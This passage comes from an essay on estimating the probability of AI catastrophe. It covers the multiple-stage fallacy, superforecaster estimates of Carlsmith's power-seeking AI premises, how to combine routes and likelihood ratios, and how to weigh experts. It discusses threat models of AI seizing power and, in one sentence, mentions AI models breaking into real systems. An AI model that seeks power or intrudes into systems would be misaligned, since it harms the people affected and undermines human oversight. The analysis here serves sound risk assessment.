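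That leaves little evidence that multiplying makes estimates too low in general. Yudkowsky picked his two examples because he thought they were bad, and the outcome of the second is still unknown. A large collection of forecasts made in stages, compared with what happened, would be better evidence.

### Which way people err

Psychologists have mostly studied a different quantity, the probability people give a combined event when they judge it as a whole. That probability tends to be too high.

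In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel 1973), people chose between gambles on a single event and gambles on a series of events. Their choices fitted the hypothesis that people's estimates for a series stay too close to the probability of the individual events. If five independent events are each 90% likely, the chance that all five happen is only 59%, but the 90% figure leads people to guess higher. For the same reason, people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen.

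Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested this against known odds. They showed 29 students samples of marbles from five boxes, then asked for the probability of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, or particular kinds from two boxes at once. The students' estimates for two boxes averaged 18 percentage points too high. After a second round of samples, the students ranked the combinations more accurately, but their estimates were still 17 points too high. In another experiment, reminders of the single-box probabilities reduced the error.

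Expertise doesn't remove the problem. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, surveyed 215 doctors about outcomes that required two steps. For example, a biopsy finds cancer only if the patient has cancer and the biopsy detects it. Of the doctors, 78% gave inconsistent probabilities, rating the whole sequence at least as likely as one of its steps. On average, their estimates for the sequence were 13 to 20 percentage points above the product of their estimates for the two steps. Asking about the steps first made no significant difference, and only one doctor gave exactly the product.

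Forecasting AI is more like estimating the chances of one-off events than like judging draws of marbles. In an experiment in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, people's estimates for two one-off events and for both happening were inconsistent in 56% of trials. They did somewhat better when they judged the chance of both last. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) found that people use different strategies in different situations, so the size of the error in one experiment is a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

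These results weaken one argument for the multiple-stage fallacy. When someone's overall estimate is higher than the product of their stage estimates, the product may be right and the overall estimate inflated. But the results don't show that people estimate the separate stages well, and the marble experiment gives some evidence that people avoid extreme numbers. The students put the chance of a solid marble at about 83% when it was 95%, and at 32% when it was 20%. Six stages at 95% multiply to 74%, while six at 83% multiply to 33%. Six stages at 32% give a product 17 times as high as six at 20%. Avoiding extreme numbers therefore makes a product too low when the stages are very likely, and too high when they are very unlikely.

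### Superforecasters on the six premises

In September 2022, the company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, to estimate how likely Carlsmith's premises are to be true. They then discussed the questions as a team, others joined in, and Good Judgment collected final answers in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the results. The table gives the median, or middle, answer to each question.

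| Premise | Carlsmith's report | September 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dangerous systems become possible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
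| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the numbers above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. The overall probability they stated was a third of the product of their medians in September 2022, but about five times the product in May 2023. Only the 2023 gap looks like the multiple-stage fallacy.

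Medians can produce such gaps even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose three people assign two premises probabilities of 10% and 100%, 100% and 10%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying the two medians gives 1%. But the three people's overall probabilities are 10%, 10% and 1%, so the median overall probability is 10%. With other answers, the median overall probability can be lower than the product of the medians. The fivefold difference is therefore weak evidence about how anyone reasoned.

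Good Judgment also asked the forecasters about the fallacy. The question explained that people might fail to assume the earlier premises or avoid extreme numbers. It then asked whether their product differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. The individual figures from September 2022 allow a comparison for 17 of the 21. Thirteen of the stated totals match the product closely, so most of these people either saw no gap or simply multiplied. One person's total was lower than the product, at 12% instead of 16%. Three were higher:

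- 5% instead of 2.8%
- 15% instead of 0.4%
- 5% instead of 0.007%

The person with the largest gap gave the last three premises 7%, 5% and 6%. It would be odd to think that the permanent loss of human power has only a 6% chance of being a catastrophe. The numbers make much more sense if the person answered without assuming the earlier premises, since all three are close to the 5% total. If so, an experienced forecaster made the mistake that Yudkowsky considers most important, and it lowered the product by a factor of about 700. These forecasters seem to make this mistake occasionally, but its effect is very large when they do.

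A version with fewer stages gave a higher figure. The May 2023 group put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, and the chance that loss of control would then lead to extinction or something comparable by 2200 at 6%. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, compared with the stated 1% for Carlsmith's scenario. The version with fewer stages covers 130 more years, which could explain the difference, so this is weak evidence that the extra stages lowered the estimate. Whether to adopt these forecasters' numbers is a question about expertise, which a later section covers.

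### People who doubt one premise often doubt others

If Carlsmith's premises depend on something like the difference between the hard and easy worlds, people who think the world is hard should give high probabilities to several of them. His earlier reviewers' answers fit this pattern. Ten of the twelve gave separate probabilities for premises 3 and 5, and the correlation between the two is 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. Without Thorstad, who gave very low probabilities to both, the correlation is 0.68.

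With only ten people, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.95, even if they were a random sample. Among the 20 superforecasters who answered both questions in September 2022, the correlation was only 0.17.

The correlation still matters to a reader who cannot decide whom to believe. Nine of the reviewers answered all six questions. Averaging their answers to each premise and multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each person's answers and then averaging the products gives 11%. The second method is correct for a reader who thinks each reviewer is equally likely to be right, because it keeps each person's answers together. Kokotajlo's product of 44% accounts for over 40% of the 11% average. For the superforecasters, the two methods give 0.9% and 1.5%.

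Kokotajlo gave an overall estimate of 65%, well above the product of his probabilities for the six premises, and he was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. The gap could also reflect routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

### Miracles and jury verdicts

Philosophers of religion have had a similar debate. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), Alvin Plantinga treated the historical case for Christianity as a chain of claims, including that God exists, that God would want to reveal something to people, and that Jesus rose from the dead. He argued that even generous probabilities for these claims multiply to a number too low to support firm belief, and called this the principle of dwindling probabilities. He still thinks people can reasonably believe in Christianity without such a case.

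Timothy McGrew, later joined by Lydia McGrew, replied that Plantinga had estimated the probability of the early claims without considering the evidence for the later ones. For example, testimony about a miracle is evidence for the miracle and also some evidence that God exists.

Suppose someone starts with a 50% credence in God and thinks a particular miracle has a 10% chance of having happened if God exists, and none otherwise. The miracle then has a probability of 5%. They hear testimony that is 20 times as likely if the miracle happened as if it didn't, which raises the probability of the miracle to 51%. The chain rule gives the same answer, because the testimony raises the probability of God to 74% and the probability of the miracle, given God, to 69%. Someone who updates only the probability of the miracle, given God, multiplies 50% by 69% and gets 34%.

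The reply shows that a chain's probability need not fall as fast as Plantinga suggested, but it doesn't show that the historical evidence is strong. Readers weighing AI risk arguments should likewise use all the evidence at every step. A reader who raises their credence in premise 4 after learning that Anthropic's models broke into real systems should also reconsider premise 3. This doesn't count the evidence twice, as long as the new credence in premise 4 assumes that premise 3 is true.

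Lawyers know this problem from civil trials, where a plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely than not. Suppose someone suing for negligence establishes a probability of 0.6 for each of three elements, that the defendant was careless, that the carelessness caused an accident, and that the accident did damage. If the elements are independent, the probability that all three are true is only 0.216. Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, report that legal scholars have proposed in response to change the rules of probability or to keep probability out of the courtroom.

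Schwartz and Sober think this is unnecessary. A plaintiff must prove each element to win, but logic doesn't require that doing so be enough, and they find that most jurisdictions' jury instructions can be read as making it necessary but not sufficient. The elements are also usually dependent, so the true probability is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. If carelessness is 60% likely, causation is 80% likely given carelessness, and damage is 95% likely given both, the whole claim is 46% likely and rightly still fails.

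Someone who finds each of Carlsmith's six premises more likely than not can't conclude from that alone that catastrophe is more likely than not. For all six to be jointly more likely than not, the probabilities of each premise given the earlier ones have to average at least about 89%.

### Checking a product

Before multiplying, the reader should write down a direct estimate of the conclusion's probability, because the product will be hard to ignore afterwards. The experiments suggest that this estimate will often be too high, so it shouldn't automatically replace the product. But a large gap between the two is a reason to look for a mistake.

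The reader should then redo the calculation with fewer stages. Carlsmith's last three premises can be merged into one question: if people have strong incentives to build such systems and safe ones are much harder to build, how likely is it that unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe by 2070? His separate answers imply 25%, and he gave 20% in his shorter version, so his numbers are fairly consistent. The superforecasters' medians from May 2023 imply 0.5%. Anyone who gave those three answers should check whether they would also have answered 0.5% to the merged question.

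If the results differ, some of the gap may come from routes that the chain leaves out, which the reader should add separately, and some may come from a premise that the direct estimate overlooked, such as whether anyone would release the systems. To check the conditional probabilities, it helps to assume the earlier premises have come true and explain how that happened. The estimate for premise 5, for example, assumes that power-seeking AI has already caused $1 trillion of damage. Perhaps testing before release is much worse than it looks today, which would make further failures more likely. Or perhaps the damage came from many small incidents that people contained, which would make a total loss of human power less likely. The probability of premise 5 should reflect both explanations.

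A reader undecided between two or three broad views can also calculate the whole chain separately for each and take a weighted average of the totals. Carlsmith's low, central and high sets of numbers gave about 1%, 5% and 40%. With weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, the average is about 13%. That is the upper limit for those weights, because it assumes the premises are all low, all central or all high together. Bates objected that a few high-risk possibilities dominate averages like this one. That is true, and the risk may well be lower than the average, but a credence has to weight those possibilities by their probability.

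If a reader gets 5% by multiplying the points' probabilities and 15% by estimating the conclusion directly, and cannot explain the difference, a credence of around 10% is more sensible than treating either method as correct.

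## Combining separate routes and supporting arguments

Carlsmith's chain describes one way for AI to cause a catastrophe. He left out misuse, for example, so a reader who wants the probability of any existential catastrophe from AI has to include that and other routes. If each route alone would be enough to cause one, the total is at least the probability of the likeliest route and at most the sum of them all. Where it falls in that range depends on how much the routes overlap. The table shows the total for five routes that each have a 10% chance.

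| How the five routes are related | Chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| No two of them can both happen | 50% |
| They are independent | 41% |
| They all need one premise that is 50% likely | 34% |
| They all need one premise that is 20% likely | 19% |
| They are one route described five ways | 10% |

The figure for independent routes is 1 − 0.9^5. The two rows below it assume that the routes are independent once the shared premise is true. If that premise is 20% likely, each route must have a 50% chance when the premise is true to keep its overall chance at 10%, so the total is 20% × (1 − 0.5^5), or 19%. If the premise is 95% likely, the total is still 41%. Most routes to an AI catastrophe need AI to surpass people at the tasks that bring power, but sharing this premise hardly changes the total for a reader who is nearly certain that it is true.

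A version of the chain rule works for routes. The reader takes the routes one at a time and estimates how likely each is if none of the earlier ones happens. In the 19% example, these probabilities are 10%, 5.6%, 2.9%, 1.5% and 0.8%. They fall because each route that doesn't happen is evidence that the shared premise is false. The chance that none of the five happens is 90% × 94.4% × 97.1% × 98.5% × 99.2%, or 81%. It is simpler to assign every possible catastrophe to exactly one route, such as whichever comes first, and add the probabilities.

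### Small overestimates of many routes

Suppose there are 50 independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance. The chance of at least one is 39%. A reader who thinks 1% seems too confident and gives each route 5% instead gets 92%. This is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, where someone who avoids low probabilities makes an unlikely event look nearly certain by listing many routes to it.

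People rarely do this calculation explicitly. More often, someone says the case for catastrophe is disjunctive and leaves the audience to assume that so many routes must add up to a high probability. The overestimates are then hard to find, because nobody has written down the individual estimates. A disjunctive case can still be sound. If the 50 routes really are independent and have a 5% chance each, the chance that at least one occurs is 92%.

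The multiple-stage fallacy and its reverse are the same mistake applied to opposite outcomes. Catastrophe could be avoided at any of the five stages in the Bentham's Bulldog estimate, so its 2.6% chance of catastrophe is also a 97.4% chance that it is avoided at one of them. A reader who suspects the multiple-stage fallacy in the 2.6% has the same reason to suspect the reverse fallacy in the 97.4%.

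### What a list does to its reader

In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Their experiments confirmed that naming the parts of an event raises its judged probability, while naming the parts of the alternative lowers it.

Doctors do this too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and they gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, before "none of the above". Those three and "none of the above" should also have added up to 50%, but they added up to 69%. The longer list lowered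 the probability of gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%.

In another of their experiments, 52 doctors each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient, from dying in the hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, yet the average probabilities added up to 164%. Each group overestimated its outcome compared with published frequencies. When only two outcomes were possible, survival or death in the hospital, the averages added up to 99%. The overestimates therefore seem to come from leaving several alternatives unnamed.

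A short list can mislead by what it omits. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked what share of failures each would cause. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Some people saw a version without three of the named branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by the same researchers, reports that students who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under "other". Students whose diagram left out the starting system, ignition and vandalism should have put 46.8% there, but they put only 14%. Experienced mechanics who saw a shortened diagram did a little better, giving 21.5% when their colleagues' answers implied 44.1%.

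The experiment shows that people barely notice what a diagram leaves out, but not which diagram gave better estimates, because nobody compared those answers with real breakdowns. Carlsmith's extra one or two percentage points for catastrophes outside his chain are a similar "other" category. If he undervalued it as much as the mechanics or the students did, the right figure would be between two and seven points. Car engines are a poor basis for an exact correction, but an upward correction would be consistent with Soares's complaint that Carlsmith had left too little room for other routes.

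Listing examples of an event doesn't always make it seem more likely. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that naming typical examples made no difference to the judged probability, while naming unusual ones lowered it. Illustrating an AI takeover with microscopic machines may therefore make it seem less likely than giving no example.

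Attaching numbers can also reverse the effect. In an experiment from *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022), people read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite, then rated how likely infection was on an unnumbered scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 56. It rose to 61 when they also read the names of seven kinds of flea that carried the infection, but fell to 48 when each name came with its own small probability. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reproduced the drop and traced much of it to a minority who miscalculated, for instance by averaging the seven probabilities instead of adding them. People who mentioned the 58% when explaining their answer showed no drop.

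Yudkowsky lists dozens of ways safety could fail and gives no probabilities, so his list may well make catastrophe feel more likely than a two-sentence version of the same argument would. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail. A reader can do this by writing out ways humanity might survive, as specifically as Yudkowsky describes the ways it might not. Someone who starts from a short list should instead look for missing routes before putting a number on "other". In both cases, the reader should calculate the total, because judging it by looking down a column of small numbers can lead to the mistake people made with the fleas.

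### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Many points on a long list are not routes but supporting points, and the reader combines them by multiplying likelihood ratios. This follows from the chain rule. Let C be the conclusion and E1 and E2 two pieces of evidence:

P(C and E1 and E2) = P(C) × P(E1 given C) × P(E2 given C and E1)

The same equation holds with "not C" in place of C. Dividing the first equation by the second gives the new odds:

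new odds = prior odds × [P(E1 given C) / P(E1 given not C)] × [P(E2 given C and E1) / P(E2 given not C and E1)]

People get the last ratio wrong. It measures what the second point adds for someone who already knows the first. It equals the second point's ordinary likelihood ratio only if the two points are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know whether the conclusion is true, learning one point doesn't change the probability of the other.

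A reader with a 5% prior, or odds of 1 to 19, might find five supporting points, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the points are conditionally independent, their ratios multiply to 7.6, which raises the probability to 29%. If all five restate one point, the first has a ratio of 1.5, the other four have a ratio of 1, and the probability rises only to 7%. If the points partly overlap, so that each of the last four has a ratio of 1.22 given the earlier ones, the probability rises to 15%.

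Small errors accumulate here, as they do with routes. Suppose a list has 20 points that are worthless as evidence, and a reader trying to be fair gives each a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Multiplied together, these ratios come to 38, which raises a 5% prior to 67%. Being fair to an author should therefore not include giving every point a little credit.

The reader also needs to count the points that fail. Suppose a point has a 60% chance of holding up if the conclusion is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Its ratio is 3 when it holds up and one half (40% divided by 80%) when it fails. If three such points hold up and two fail, and they are conditionally independent, the combined ratio is 6.75, compared with 27 if the reader leaves out the failures.

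### One bit for all the weak arguments

In the forum post *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Logan Zoellner gives all the weak arguments for catastrophe a single combined ratio of 2. This doubles the odds, which Zoellner calls one bit of evidence. Zoellner thinks they don't deserve separate credit because most of them rephrase the same argument, that AGI will be powerful, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things, and that AGI could therefore doom everyone.

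Zoellner gives no credit to bad arguments, which are long lists of claims that mostly lack evidence. Yudkowsky's list is the main example. Zoellner reasons that a longer argument has more details that must be true, and that people cherry-pick so readily that anyone given 100 arguments for one side could produce 100 for the other. Zoellner thinks surveying many experts or using a prediction market is a better way to average over all the arguments.

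Zoellner's post starts from 13%, a figure from the prediction market site Manifold, and says that one more bit would raise it to 30%. The correct figure is 23%. A probability of 13% is odds of 13 to 87, or about 0.15 to 1, and one bit doubles the odds to 0.30 to 1. Zoellner seems to have read the new odds as a probability. Reaching 30% would require multiplying the original odds by about 2.9, which takes about one and a half bits.

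The correction favors Zoellner's low estimate, and even one bit of evidence may be too much to add. The post assumes for the sake of argument that nobody betting on Manifold has heard that AGI might be dangerous. If the bettors have already accounted for the weak arguments, adding the bit counts those arguments twice, and the reader should stay at 13%.

Commenters disputed the prior instead. One agreed that the arguments for doom were incomplete or bad, but said the same of the arguments for survival. This commenter chose a prior of about 50% because no species has ever built something smarter than itself. One bit of evidence raises that to 67%, so the choice between the two priors matters far more than the bit does.

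Zoellner is right that restatements of an argument should share one ratio, but ignoring a long list altogether is harder to defend. Anyone can write 100 points for either side, but they can't make all of them hold up when checked, and checking a random sample gives a reader some evidence about the rest. Zoellner also asks for a single, simple argument that uses only claims that are self-evident or backed by evidence. That is a sensible standard for a proof, but it would exclude a case made of 20 modest, separate pieces of evidence, however strong they were together.

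### Leaky buckets and cables

Philosophers of religion have argued for decades over whether weak arguments can add up. In *God and Philosophy* (1966), Antony Flew dismissed the idea that several failed proofs of God's existence could together make a good case. If one leaky bucket won't hold water, he wrote, there is no reason to think that ten will.

Richard Swinburne replied in *The Existence of God* (1979) that buckets can be fitted inside one another so that the holes don't line up. He distinguished arguments that make a conclusion more probable than not from arguments that only raise its probability. He thought several arguments of the second kind, such as those from the order of the universe and from religious experience, together make God's existence more probable than not. Charles Sanders Peirce argued in 1868 that philosophical reasoning should resemble a cable, which can be strong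 although its fibers are thin, rather than a chain, which is never stronger than its weakest link.

Likelihood ratios show when Flew is right and when Swinburne is. Ten arguments, each with a ratio of 1, leave a 5% prior at 5%, as Flew would expect. Ten conditionally independent arguments, each with a ratio of 1.5, raise it to 75%, as Swinburne would expect. An argument can fail as a proof and still have a ratio above 1, so showing that each argument is inconclusive doesn't settle which case applies. The arguments may also share a weakness. If ten arguments about AI all assume that training produces strange goals, they all fail if that assumption is false, and combining them doesn't protect against this.

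Peirce's cable suits supporting points, but a chain is the better picture of Carlsmith's six premises.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a similar distinction between two ways of making decisions in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into key questions, makes a best guess about each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. Karnofsky says this method makes a person's assumptions easy to see. In cluster thinking, a person considers the question from several perspectives, some of them crude, and weighs their conclusions by how uncertain each one is.

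Cluster thinkers also limit the influence of any uncertain perspective, however extreme its conclusion. They would give an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising. This can look like a refusal to do the arithmetic, but probability theory supports something close to it. Suppose that an argument, if it works, favors catastrophe by 1,000 to 1. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that it is faulty and would have pointed to catastrophe whatever the truth was. The likelihood ratio is then:

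(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1) = about 10

The chance of a hidden fault limits the ratio. Even if the argument, if sound, favored catastrophe by a million to one, the ratio would still be about 10. Someone who applies this limit will respond too weakly to an extreme argument that is sound, until they have checked it well enough to lower the chance of a fault.

Karnofsky also observed that people who rely on sequence thinking often seem naive about unfamiliar subjects but eventually understand them more deeply, while cluster thinkers often start with reasonable beliefs but improve less with study. This is one person's impression, but it applies to a reader who can check only a few points. Such a reader can use a chain of reasoning to identify the premises the conclusion needs, then treat the result as one perspective among several and weight it by how much of the chain they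 have checked.

### How many arguments AI Impacts' ten amount to

The reader needs to know which points overlap before multiplying or adding their probabilities. A useful test for any two points is whether a single, reasonably likely discovery would undermine both. The unlikely news that AI had permanently stopped improving would undermine nearly every argument for catastrophe, so it wouldn't show which ones overlap.

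*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by the research group AI Impacts, is a good list to practice on because its arguments often share scenarios or evidence, as the group warns in a footnote. The table uses the test to group the arguments. The last column ranks them by how much each one raised people's estimates of the risk in a survey by AI Impacts.

| Argument | In plain words | Group | Rank in the survey |
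|---|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AI systems with goals that are bad for people gain the power to achieve them. | AI with bad goals | Middle |
| Second species | Humans dominate other animals because of superior abilities, so AI with better ones will dominate humans. | AI with bad goals | Middle |
| Loss of control via inferiority | AI makes better decisions, so people hand most decisions over to it. | AI with bad goals | Middle |
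| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how these systems work inside, so powerful ones may do great unintended harm. | AI with bad goals | Low |
| Human non-alignment | AI lets some people create a future that most others would consider catastrophic. | Powerful people | High |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and widens access to them. | Dangerous technology | High |
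| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices. | Pace and competition | High |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that produces results nobody wants. | Pace and competition | Low |
| Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, which generally bring large risks. | General | Low |
| Expert opinion | Experts think the risk is substantial. | Indirect | Lowest |

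If researchers discovered that training reliably gives AI systems the goals their developers intend, all four arguments in the first group would become much less worrying. A discovery that superior intelligence brings little power would undermine three of the same four. AI Impacts gives some evidence for this in its counterarguments, where it notes that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them.

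The same discovery about training would not stop people from misusing AI, and might help them by making their systems do exactly what they wanted. Human non-alignment and catastrophic tools both involve misuse, but they belong in separate groups because restricting access to powerful models could reduce one risk while increasing the other.

The arguments about speed and competition overlap because better cooperation would weaken both. A commenter on the list expects AI to help rivals cooperate, for instance by spotting treaty violations in satellite images or serving as a neutral inspector inside weapons programs. If that worked, they could agree to compete less and slow down.

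Most of the ten arguments describe routes to catastrophe, so the reader should add one probability per group. If a reader puts the route through bad goals at 8%, treating the four arguments in that group as independent routes of 8% each would give 28%. The black box argument is a reason to expect bad goals to go unnoticed, so it should inform the 8% estimate and not be added as a separate route. If the reader also gives 3% to powerful people, 2% to dangerous technology, and 2% to pace and competition, and counts each catastrophe in only one group, the total is 15%. A reader who wants the probability of Carlsmith's outcome should leave out the two misuse groups. The argument from large impacts adds nothing for someone who has already considered what those impacts might be.

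AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports a survey of about 570 Americans in four polls, the largest of which had 500 participants. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. Every argument got an average rating between 2 and 3. In the largest poll, 65% of participants didn't change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it.

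The survey also included a control argument, presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, that said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, though also the third worst at raising people's estimates. In an earlier poll that printed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. AI Impacts describes the survey as small and scrappy, and each person saw only one argument, so it can't show whether several together would persuade people more. But if an irrelevant argument about music can seem as compelling as the real ones, a reader shouldn't turn a feeling of being persuaded directly into a likelihood ratio.

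The argument from expert opinion did worst, which surprised the researchers because people often use it in public. Participants started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, while the argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. A commenter suggested that participants may have moved towards the experts' number, which for most of them meant lowering their estimate.

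## Using expert opinion for what you cannot check

After checking a few of Yudkowsky's points and combining the results, a reader still has dozens that they cannot judge. Other people have spent years on those points, and the reader can weigh their opinions with likelihood ratios, like any other evidence. These ratios are hard to estimate because the experts disagree and the reader doesn't know enough to tell which of them are right.

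The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked when a novice can justifiably trust one of two rival experts more than the other. Much of what experts argue is what he calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell from their own knowledge whether it is true. He lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
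- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by third parties, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

### Which field the experts belong to

In Goldman's strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and arguments thoroughly but may still have the wrong answer. Readers can identify only the weaker kind of expert on AI catastrophe, because nobody yet has the right answers to check anyone's beliefs against.

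It isn't obvious which profession to ask, either. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), but warn that the respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical forces that affect AI. Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but know less about AI research. AI safety researchers know the arguments best, but many of them chose the work because they already believed the arguments.

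*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or whether people who are already worried go and learn the arguments.

Expert opinion is more useful when it addresses one premise at a time. AI researchers are well placed to judge Carlsmith's premise 1, on whether dangerous systems will be possible, and alignment researchers to judge premise 3, on how hard it is to build safe ones. Economists may know more about the incentives in premise 2. Specialists in security and government may know more about premise 5, on whether people could contain a disaster that had already done $1 trillion of damage. A reader stuck on premise 5 learns more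 from a security specialist's view of it than from a machine learning researcher's overall probability of doom.

### Arguments, credentials and interests

A novice who can't follow the arguments in a debate may still notice who is winning. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every point the other side raises, and the other side never manages to answer hers, this is some evidence that she knows more. He gives less weight to quick, smooth replies, since a skilled debater can produce those without being right. In the dispute over AI risk, the best-informed people on each side have answers to each other's main points, so checking who has answers rarely separates them. Written exchanges at least make it easier to see who ignored an objection and who, like Harms and Bentham's Bulldog, conceded one.

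You can't use credentials to choose between the experts either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work that led to today's AI. Hinton and Bengio have warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. LeCun thinks the probability is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. A credential also shows only that established people in a field were satisfied with someone. The people who test new doctors have seen which treatments work, but nobody has comparable experience with superhuman AI.

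Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs that found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader therefore learns very little from a favorable company-sponsored study, because nearly all company-sponsored studies are favorable.

Interests can bias claims about AI risk in either direction. AI companies gain if the public thinks their products are safe, although critics also accuse them of exaggerating the danger to make the products seem powerful. Safety organizations raise money because donors think the risk is high. A statement is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests. For example, Carlsmith gave his double-digit probability of disaster while announcing that he was joining an AI company. But he had held a similar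 view for years, so the statement is better evidence that he was sincere than that he was right.

Goldman worries more about biases that affect a whole field, since novices can seldom detect them. People competing for grants may all overstate how strong their evidence is, which would make their agreement less informative than it seems.

### Ten experts or one

Suppose a reader thinks AI catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening, then learns that ten experts expect it. If each expert's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 2 and the opinions are conditionally independent, the ratios multiply to 1,024, and the reader's estimate rises to 98%. If nine of the experts copied the tenth, the combined ratio is only 2, and the estimate rises to 9.5%.

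Goldman makes the argument with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If X is the guru, Y is a follower and H is the claim, the likelihood ratio for both of them believing H is:

[P(X believes H, given H) / P(X believes H, given not H)] × [P(Y believes H, given H and X's belief) / P(Y believes H, given not H and X's belief)]

A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether H is true or false, so the second bracket is 1 divided by 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence for H. Someone who copies the guru only 40% of the time also adds no evidence, as long as they are equally likely to copy his true and false opinions. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

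The philosopher David Coady replied in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that this principle is not generally true. Followers who would accept anything their guru said may still have taken care in choosing him, so the size of his following can be evidence that he is reliable. Goldman's calculation leaves this out because it treats who follows whom as given.

Suppose the guru is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a useless one, who is right half the time. On average he is right 70% of the time, so his opinion has a likelihood ratio of 70 to 30, or 2.3, which raises a 5% credence to 11%. If a crowd of careful followers convinces the reader that he is the good judge, the ratio becomes 9 and the credence rises to 32%. More followers can't raise it further, because their choice to follow him is evidence only about whether he is a good judge. This supports Coady's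 view that followers can count for something, as well as Goldman's point that ten of them don't count as ten experts.

Most experts are somewhere in between. Someone who hears the guru's reasons, looks for flaws and then agrees provides some evidence, because they might have found a flaw. If the first of ten experts has a likelihood ratio of 2 and each of the other nine adds a ratio of 1.1, the reader's credence rises from 5% to 20%.

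The philosopher John Pollock suggested that a novice who knows of no connection between two experts may treat them as independent. Goldman thinks this is the wrong default, because people in one field often learn from the same third person. AI risk is a clear example, since Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and spread the arguments.

A reader can look for signs that experts formed their opinions independently. Christiano rejected many of Yudkowsky's points, so when he agrees with one, that is much better evidence for it than agreement from someone who accepted the whole list. When experts disagree, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more independent. Five independent experts whose opinions each have a likelihood ratio of 2 have a combined ratio of 32, while twenty people repeating a single source with a ratio of 2 still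 have a combined ratio of 2.

### Who joins the field, and who stays out

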